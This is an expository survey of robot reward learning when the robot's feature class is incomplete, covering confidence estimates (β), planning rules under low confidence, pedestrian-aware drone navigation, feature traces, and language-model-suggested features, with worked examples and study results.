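Suppose a robot can put a cup in three places with feature values of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle place the unique best choice, because any weights that favour one end over the middle also favour the middle over the other end. If someone orders the robot to put the cup in the middle, it treats the order as a mistake and puts the cup somewhere else. Now add a third feature with a value of 1 in the middle and 0 at the ends. The order makes sense for someone who cares about that feature, so the robot can obey. A larger class can explain more choices, which makes the class harder to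 reject and the robot more likely to treat an order as intended.

Milli and colleagues also use the robot's obedience to detect missing features. A robot that chooses the weights under which the orders are most likely will follow the first order it receives if any weights make that order best. Their robot therefore begins by obeying a fixed number of orders, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed had that order come first. If the share it would have obeyed is noticeably below 100 percent, the robot concludes that its features are probably wrong and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate of the weights. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and about as well when none were.

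The check amounts to an exact feasibility test on single choices, and it often misses an inadequate class. It lets the robot use different weights to explain each order, so a set of orders can pass even though no single θ explains them all. It also detects less as the number of features grows. If the robot has one feature and ten possible actions, only the actions with the highest and lowest values can be best, so an order given for unrelated reasons passes 20 percent of the time. If it has nine or more features and the ten actions are in general position, every action is best under some weights, so every order passes. The simulated people in the paper cared about ten features and usually had ten actions to choose from, and with ten actions a robot that lacked only one of those features would always pass. No people took part in the simulations, and the actions had random feature values, so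 the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size on a real robot.

### Four ways to plan when confidence is low

The test based on β can also produce a warning, and the engineer has to decide what the robot does next. Bobu and colleagues suggest four rules. The robot can stop and ask for clarification when β is low under every objective, which they recommend when a person and a robot work together, for example to carry something. It can disregard the input and carry on with its task, which they consider suitable for an assistive robot that receives occasional corrections. It can plan a path with the lowest average cost over its beliefs:

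minimise Σ b(θ, β) C_θ(x)

Or it can multiply each objective's cost by β before averaging, so that the objectives it is most confident about count for more:

minimise Σ b(θ, β) β C_θ(x)

Both formulas sum over every pair of θ and β. The paper also describes a planner that would account for what the robot might learn from later input, but the calculation is too large for realistic problems.

The three-path example shows how the rules differ. Path A avoids the laptop, path B stays low, and path D does neither but protects the person's shirt. One demonstration of D is enough for the robot to raise the flag.

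| Rule | What the robot does after one demonstration of D |
|---|---|
| Stop and ask | Waits for the person to explain |
| Disregard the input | Follows whichever path it had already planned |
| Average over θ and β | Picks A or B, which each cost 0.57, over D, which costs 1.14 |
| Weight each cost by β | Picks A or B, which each cost 0.28, over D, which costs 0.55 |

Neither averaging rule chooses the path that the person has just demonstrated. When the robot attributes the person's input to β = 0, its belief about θ doesn't change, so a robot that averages plans as if the person had done nothing, as Bobu and colleagues point out. This is better than the false certainty that a robot with a fixed β can reach, but it doesn't help the person.

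With a linear class, a robot that averages over θ chooses the same path as one that is certain the average weights are right, because the average of θ · Φ(x) equals the average θ multiplied by Φ(x). Uncertainty about θ therefore doesn't make the robot slow down or leave more room, unless one of its features happens to reward that.

Weighting by β has a similar limitation. If β is 0.01 for every objective, the rule multiplies every cost by 0.01 and the ranking of paths stays the same. If β is exactly zero, every path has zero cost and the choice depends on how the planning software breaks ties. The rule only makes a difference when the robot is more confident about some objectives than others. For example, if someone who cares about the laptop demonstrates A twice, path B's cost is 2.8 times path A's under simple averaging and 5.0 times path A's after weighting by β. To make the robot careful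 when its confidence is low, an engineer could add a cost that β doesn't scale, such as a penalty for moving fast near people. That cost would dominate when β is low.

Ignoring the input protects the robot's weights, and in the study of corrections by Bobu and colleagues, a related update reduced regret when a feature was missing. But ignoring the input is safe only if the robot's existing plan is safe. Suppose a robot arm is carrying hot coffee over someone's lap, and the person shoves it away. Because the robot has no feature for bodies, it interprets the shove as wasted effort and ignores it. When the person lets go, the arm returns to its path over their lap. People often push a robot because its current plan is dangerous, and when the robot's class can't represent the danger, β will tend to be low.

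Stopping to ask is the only one of the four rules that can bring in information from outside the class. It takes up the person's time, so the threshold for asking should depend on what could go wrong. If a burn is 100 times as bad as an interruption, the robot should ask whenever the chance that its plan will burn someone is above 1 percent. If the worst outcome is a cup in the wrong place, and that is only twice as bad as an interruption, the robot should ask only when the chance of it reaches 50 percent. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when the arm is holding hot coffee above someone's lap. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot switch to a predefined fallback when no action has an adequate safety margin, and that engineers check confidence estimates against observed accuracy. For the coffee robot, a sensible fallback would be to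 draw the cup slowly away from the person and then ask.

### Caution around pedestrians

Low confidence leads more naturally to caution when the robot knows its own objective and is unsure only about what other people will do. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a small drone that must fly across a room without hitting a person walking there. The drone assumes that the person is heading for a known place by the shortest route and uses the noisily rational model to predict each step. It keeps a probability for each of about ten possible values of β and updates these probabilities every time the person moves. Older observations gradually lose influence, so confidence can recover.

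Suppose the person can take a one-metre step in any of eight directions, and their goal is far ahead. A sideways step adds about a metre to the journey, and a diagonal step forwards adds about 0.3 metres. The model then gives these probabilities:

| Step | β = 10 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 90% | 13% |
| Diagonally forwards, to one given side | 5% | 13% |
| Directly sideways, to one given side | 0.004% | 12% |

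The drone rejects any point on its path where the probability of a collision is above 1 percent. At β = 10, it will fly close beside the person. At β = 0.05, the person is likely enough to move in any direction that flying this close would exceed the limit, so the drone has to leave more room or wait. A single sideways step is about 3,000 times as probable at β = 0.05 as at β = 10, so if the person steps around a puddle that the drone doesn't know about, the drone's belief shifts toward the lower value almost at once.

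Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared a drone that inferred β with drones whose β was fixed at 0.05 or 10, measuring each drone's closest approach and flight time.

| What the drone didn't know | Closest approach | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | About the same for all three | About the same for all three |
| A coffee spill that people walked around | Farther from the person when the drone inferred β | Shorter when the drone inferred β |
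| One of the places people walked to | About the same for all three | Several seconds shorter when the drone inferred β |

With the coffee spill, the drone that always had low confidence came closer to people than the one that inferred β, so always distrusting the model isn't a safe default. The study is a limited test of safety because the recorded people couldn't react to the drone. The drone also treated the risk of a path's riskiest single moment as the risk of the whole path, which can underestimate the danger, and it replanned often to compensate. The researchers also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration.

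Wider predictions make the drone careful because its objective already includes not hitting the person. They wouldn't help a robot carrying coffee if it has no feature for the person's shirt. That robot could predict exactly where someone will sit, but its objective would still give it no reason to keep the coffee away from them.

Caution is also harder to manage when several people share a small room. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled robot patrolled a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room while up to five people walked between changing goals. The robot inferred β and each person's goal together. To do this quickly, the software simulated 8,192 possible futures per person in parallel on a graphics processor, which let it predict one person's movements about 125 times a second in a timing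 test.

At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions of people's movements filled most of the free space. The predictions covered the next three seconds, in which a person walking at a typical speed of 1.42 metres per second can go about 4.3 metres. A circle of that radius has a larger area than the whole room. Lu and colleagues fixed this by having the software treat fast movement as practically impossible for anyone standing still. This gives the robot room to drive, but it relies on people not setting off suddenly.

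The robot reached 1.1 metres per second, and the researchers also saw near misses, which they blame on tracking errors and on differences between their models and reality. People also adjusted their routes to the robot, which made them harder to predict. Because Lu and colleagues didn't run the same trials with a fixed β, we can't tell how much inferring β helped. In one of their two set-ups, the robot kept to its previous path when it couldn't find a collision-free one within a tenth of a second. That path may have been safe when the robot planned it, but people had moved since.

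## How can the robot find what its class lacks?

A robot that stops to ask for help can't work out from a low β what to ask about. When someone pushes a cup away from their shirt, the robot computes β̂ from the size of the wasted part of the push and discards its direction. Even the direction would be a weak clue, because a push away from the chest may also be a push towards the window or away from a pile of papers.

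The right repair depends on the cause. If the robot has no feature for people's bodies, it needs a new one. If its laptop feature stopped working because somebody moved the laptop, it needs to correct that feature. If the person giving demonstrations was careless about a feature the robot already has, it needs better demonstrations.

### Teaching a new feature by hand

After an alarm, the person can teach the robot the missing feature separately, as in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020). The robot could instead collect more demonstrations and train a neural network on them to try to discover the feature, but a demonstration combines everything the person cares about in one path, so many different rewards can explain it.

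When β falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces, which are movements that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach the robot about the laptop, the person holds the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. A trace doesn't have to be a sensible way to carry a cup, so traces can cover places that no good demonstration would visit.

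The person doesn't have to put a number on the feature at each point. The robot assumes that the feature's value, φ(s), falls along the trace, so every earlier position s should have a higher value than every later one. A trace with 39 positions, the average in the experiments, gives 741 comparisons, and ten such traces give 7,410. People don't always move perfectly, so the robot applies the noisily rational model to each pair:

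P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

It then trains a small neural network to compute φ, with values between 0 and 1, to maximize the probability of the comparisons. The training also treats the starting points of all traces as equal, and likewise the end points, so that values are comparable across traces.

The robot adds φ to its class with a weight of zero and goes back to the push that set off the alarm. The push changes the value of φ, so the standard update now adjusts φ's weight and the robot plans a new path.

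Bobu and colleagues first taught six features to a real seven-jointed arm themselves, then checked what it had learned at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the traces. The errors were much smaller than those of an untrained network. The arm learned the hardest feature, which penalised hitting two objects or passing between them, only roughly. The researchers then gave the robot two features and withheld a third. A robot that learned the third from traces recovered the true reward more accurately than a neural network trained on demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). The robot also planned better paths between 100 random pairs of start and end points.

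In the user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds used a cursor to drag a simulated arm, because the pandemic ruled out sessions with the real one. Each person gave ten traces per feature for distance from the table, from a laptop and from a person. The features learned from these traces were far better than untrained networks and not significantly worse than those the researchers had taught (p = 0.096), although a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Rewards built on the participants' features were more accurate than those the neural network learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

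These results concern teaching the robot a missing feature, and the researchers assumed it had already detected that something was missing. They chose which feature to withhold and told participants which features to teach. Someone who pushes hot coffee away from their lap may find it harder to say what was wrong, and Bobu and colleagues note that a concern such as comfort may be too abstract to act out. The researchers also had to choose the network's inputs. When it received both positions and orientations, it picked up accidental patterns, so they gave it one or the other. To choose, they had to know whether the missing feature depended on the cup's position or its tilt.

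Traces can also contain the same coincidental correlations as demonstrations. If the person sits behind their laptop while teaching, a movement away from their shirt is usually also a movement away from the laptop. The network could then learn a second laptop feature in place of the new one. To prevent this, the person has to include traces in which the two distances change separately, or move the laptop between traces.

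*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* extends the method to a robot that starts with no features. The person teaches the features one at a time and then gives demonstrations to set the weights. This usually worked better than training a network on demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

### Missing, or just in the wrong place?

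A learned feature may depend on where things were during training. Suppose the robot learned its laptop feature with the laptop in the middle of the table, and somebody then moved the laptop to the left. The feature still penalises the middle. When the person pushes the cup away from the laptop's new position, the values of the robot's features don't change, so β̂ is low. A robot that treats every low β̂ as a sign of a missing feature would learn another laptop feature, and then another the next time the laptop moved. Its class would keep growing, which would make later demonstrations easier to fit by chance.

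Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the robot a way to check for this before it asks for a new feature. The robot measures how far each object has moved since training and calls this shift Δ. It then slides both its planned path and the corrected path by the same amount, back to where they would have been relative to the laptop's old position. For each feature, it finds the smallest push u*_Δ that would have produced the same change there, and computes

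β̂_Δ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*_Δ‖²))

This is the formula for β̂ from the correction test, applied to the shifted paths. If β̂_Δ is high for a feature, the robot concludes that the feature belongs to the object that moved and shifts it to the object's new position. If β̂_Δ is low for every feature, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks the person to teach it.

The experiment consists of one main case on a simulated seven-jointed arm, with a laptop and a vase. The robot had a feature for each object but didn't know which feature went with which object. After the laptop moved, someone pushed the arm away from its new position:

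| | Laptop feature | Vase feature |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected path | 0 | 0 |
| Planned path, shifted | 20.13 | 0 |
| Corrected path, shifted | 18.6 | 0 |

Neither feature could explain the push without the shift. With the shift, the laptop feature fell by about 1.5. The person's push was the smallest that would have caused this fall, so β̂_Δ was high. The vase feature stayed at zero, as it would have without any push, so its β̂_Δ was low. The robot moved the laptop feature and left the vase feature where it was.

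The diagnosis starts only after a firm push, because β̂ depends on force as well as direction. A light nudge away from the laptop would produce a high β̂ even though it changed neither feature, so the robot would not start the diagnosis.

The robot can also attribute a correction to the wrong object. Suppose the person now sits next to the laptop's new position and pushes the cup away from their shirt. The shifted laptop feature explains this push well, so the robot moves that feature and never asks about the shirt. Lourenço and colleagues assume that people correct one feature at a time, and they leave how to tell a faulty class from a faulty model of the person to future work. They present no user study or error rates, so the case shows that the calculation can work, but not how often.

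### Asking about a feature the robot already has

Learning another feature wouldn't help if the laptop feature is merely underspecified, meaning that the demonstrations contain too little information about it. Merker and colleagues look for underspecified features by examining how the demonstrations vary, since someone attending to the laptop should keep a fairly consistent distance from it.

For each feature i, the robot computes the variance over its n demonstrations,

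σᵢ² = Σⱼ (Φᵢ(xⱼ) − Φ̄ᵢ)² / (n − 1)

where xⱼ is the jth demonstration and Φ̄ᵢ is the feature's average. The size of this number depends on the units and the task, so the robot needs something to compare it with. The researchers simulate a demonstrator for every possible subset of the features, who attends to the features in the subset and ignores the rest. They draw ten demonstrations at a time from each simulated person and record the variances. This gives two reference distributions for each feature, one for people who attend to it and one for people who ignore it.

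The robot then considers every set H of features that the person might have neglected and picks the most probable:

P(H | σ₁², …, σₖ²) ∝ P(H) × P(σ₁² | o₁) × … × P(σₖ² | oₖ)

Here oᵢ is 0 if feature i is in H and 1 if it isn't, and each factor comes from the matching reference distribution. Four features give 16 possible sets and eight give 256, so the list of features has to stay short. When the scene contains irrelevant objects, a language model (GPT-5.2) first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task.

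Suppose the observed variance in laptop distance is six times as probable if the person ignored the laptop as it would be if they attended to it. For each of the other three features, the observed variance is four times as probable if the person attended to that feature. If all 16 sets were equally likely beforehand, the set containing only the laptop now has a probability of 6/7 × (4/5)³, or about 0.44. No other set has a probability above 0.11, so the robot asks about the laptop, even though that set is more likely to be wrong than right.

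The question follows a template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." The person then gives more demonstrations that focus on the laptop. When the robot learns from both batches, the confidence parameters βᵢ are set by hand instead of estimated. In the original demonstrations, βᵢ is low for the laptop and high for everything else, and in the new ones it is the reverse. A single set of weights θ has to explain both batches. With a low βᵢ, the laptop feature hardly affects the probability of the original demonstrations, so the robot no longer takes their varying distances from the laptop as a sign that the person doesn't care about it. For the same reason, it doesn't conclude from the new batch that the person has stopped caring about keeping the cup upright.

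In simulation, an arm carried a cup across a table. The simulated person ignored one or two of four features in ten demonstrations, then provided up to five more. When the person had ignored one feature, asking about the feature with suspicious variance recovered the reward better than asking about features at random, and nearly as well as knowing the right feature in advance. When the person had ignored two, the method still did better, but by how much depended on the pair. It also worked after the researchers added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions. These demonstrators suited the detector unusually well because they came from the same kind of model as the reference distributions. They either attended to a feature throughout or ignored it completely, while real people will often do something in between.

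In the user study, 12 people guided a real arm. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: after receiving no guidance, after watching the robot carry out the task as it currently understood it, and after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. They did two tasks in each condition and gave three demonstrations per task. The researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test paths.

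| Before demonstrating, the person | Change in normalised reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Watched the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Heard an explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Explanations did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but workload and preference didn't differ significantly. The gain was small, about 2 percent of the scale, but without an explanation the extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse.

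Much of the benefit came from the reweighting. When the researchers gave every demonstration the same weight, the change with explanations was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they reweighted the demonstrations in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Merker and colleagues argue that reweighting is only justified after an explanation, because otherwise the robot can't determine what the person was attending to. That seems right, because people who had watched the robot often misidentified the neglected feature, so assuming they had found it would often have been wrong.

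The right feature was in the class from the start, so the study is not evidence that a robot can discover a missing one. The researchers also chose which feature the robot would name, so the explanation was always correct and the study does not test whether variance can detect what real people neglect.

The robot can't compute the variance of a feature it's missing. If someone is protecting their shirt, their distance from the laptop may vary with where they sit, so the robot would ask about the laptop. A helpful person would demonstrate keeping a careful distance from the laptop, and the robot would learn a preference the person doesn't have. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether the feature matters at all. It could also ask whether there is anything else it should consider, which would give the person a chance to mention the shirt.

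Even a correct question can be ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about the laptop, some participants kept the cup as far away as they could, while others moved it closer than usual to show a safe working distance. Between participants, the standard deviation of the cup's distance from the laptop rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with an explanation. If a robot pooled demonstrations from several people, its variance test could misclassify this disagreement as inattention.

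### Letting a language model suggest the feature

Feature traces require a person who knows what is missing. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about what people care about, so it may generate a feature the engineer missed, such as one for the coffee drinker's clothes. That feature is only a guess, so the robot has to test it against the demonstrations.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, give GPT-4o a description of the task and two paths: the person's demonstration and the best path under the robot's current objective. GPT-4o names the feature most likely to explain the difference and writes code to compute it. IRL then fits new weights and the robot plans again. GPT-4o keeps suggesting features until the new path is close enough to the demonstration. The robot accepts or rejects the objective as a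 whole and never removes an individual suggested feature, although IRL can give a useless one very little weight.

The learned objectives worked well in scenes with new goals. On a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, they scored at least 0.99 on three grid tasks and 0.90 for a simulated arm that had lacked a laptop feature. But a real robot couldn't use the stopping rule from these simulations, because the rule measured the distance between paths in terms of the true features, including the one the robot was supposed to be missing. Peng and colleagues say that in practice a person would ideally judge whether the robot is doing the right thing.

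*ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024) describes a test that doesn't need the true features. A vision-language model writes code for a set of features from images of a demonstration. IRL sets the weights and trains a controller, and the software compares the feature totals of the controller's movements with those of the demonstrations. The vision-language model then uses any differences to revise its code.

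On nine simulated robot tasks, this method scored 42.3 percent higher on average than Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes the whole reward from a text description. Without the revisions, the score on a cabinet-opening task fell from 0.36 to zero. The demonstrations also seem to have added something that GPT-4o hadn't memorised. When the researchers changed a standard task so that a four-legged robot had to run backwards, their method scored 9.30 and Eureka 5.62. However, trained controllers supplied the demonstrations, and the scores are the best of three runs.

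Comparing feature totals is a poor way to find a feature the model lacks. If the model has features only for the laptop, the table and effort, a controller can match the demonstrations on all three totals while carrying the cup right past the person's shirt. IRL also adjusts the weights to shrink the differences between the controller's totals and those of the demonstrations. Matching totals therefore don't show that the feature list is complete, although a mismatch is a good reason to revise it.

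In other work, the language model writes the entire reward function. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) starts with a group of reward programs and scores each one on whether it gives high values to situations from the demonstrations and low values to negative examples, which come from random behaviour or other tasks. The language model receives the cases that a program got wrong and writes a modified version. Only the best-scoring programs go on to the next round.

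On 20 levels of a simple grid game, eight expert demonstrations per level were enough to produce reward programs that ranked every unseen expert example above every negative one. But on a new level about opening matching doors, an agent trained with the learned reward succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for one trained with the true reward. The program may have scored situations outside the test set incorrectly, or it may have given the agent too little guidance along the way. Sapora and colleagues generally attribute such failures to poor guidance. The grid test also used only the last moment of each expert demonstration, so it couldn't detect a preference about the route taken.

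Another experiment used 28 human demonstrations on the clock app of an Android phone. The researchers held back a fifth of these for testing, only about six. The negative examples came from other apps, so a program that did little more than recognise the clock app might have passed much of the test.

The choice of negative examples matters even more when a feature is missing. If none of them shows a cup near someone's shirt, a program that protects the shirt has no advantage over one that ignores it. *GRACE* can optionally train an agent on the best program so far and add the agent's behaviour to the negative examples, which could help here. If the agent carries the cup past the shirt and the person never did, a program that protects the shirt can use that difference to tell them apart. Sapora and colleagues used this step for simulated walking robots but not for the grid game or the phone,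 so they haven't tested it with demonstrations from people.

Keeping the best-scoring programs also doesn't guarantee that any of them is good enough. *PROF* (2025) describes a similar system that ranks reward programs and refines the top one. One program will rank first even if they all ignore the shirt. Bayes' rule has the same problem when every objective in a class is wrong. An absolute standard is still necessary, such as a minimum β on demonstrations that the language model hasn't seen.

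A suggestion can pass an absolute standard and still be wrong. In the three-path example, someone protecting their shirt demonstrates path D, which had a probability of about 0.11 under each of the robot's objectives at β = 2. Suppose a language model suggests a body penalty, which is 0 on path D and 1 on the other two. An objective based on it gives D a probability of 0.79, and the alarm stops. But if there is a plant on the table and D is also the only path that avoids it, a plant penalty gives D a probability of 0.79 too. More demonstrations of D wouldn't separate the two suggestions, but a demonstration with the plant moved would. Because the suggestions are in words, the robot could also ask the person which one is right.
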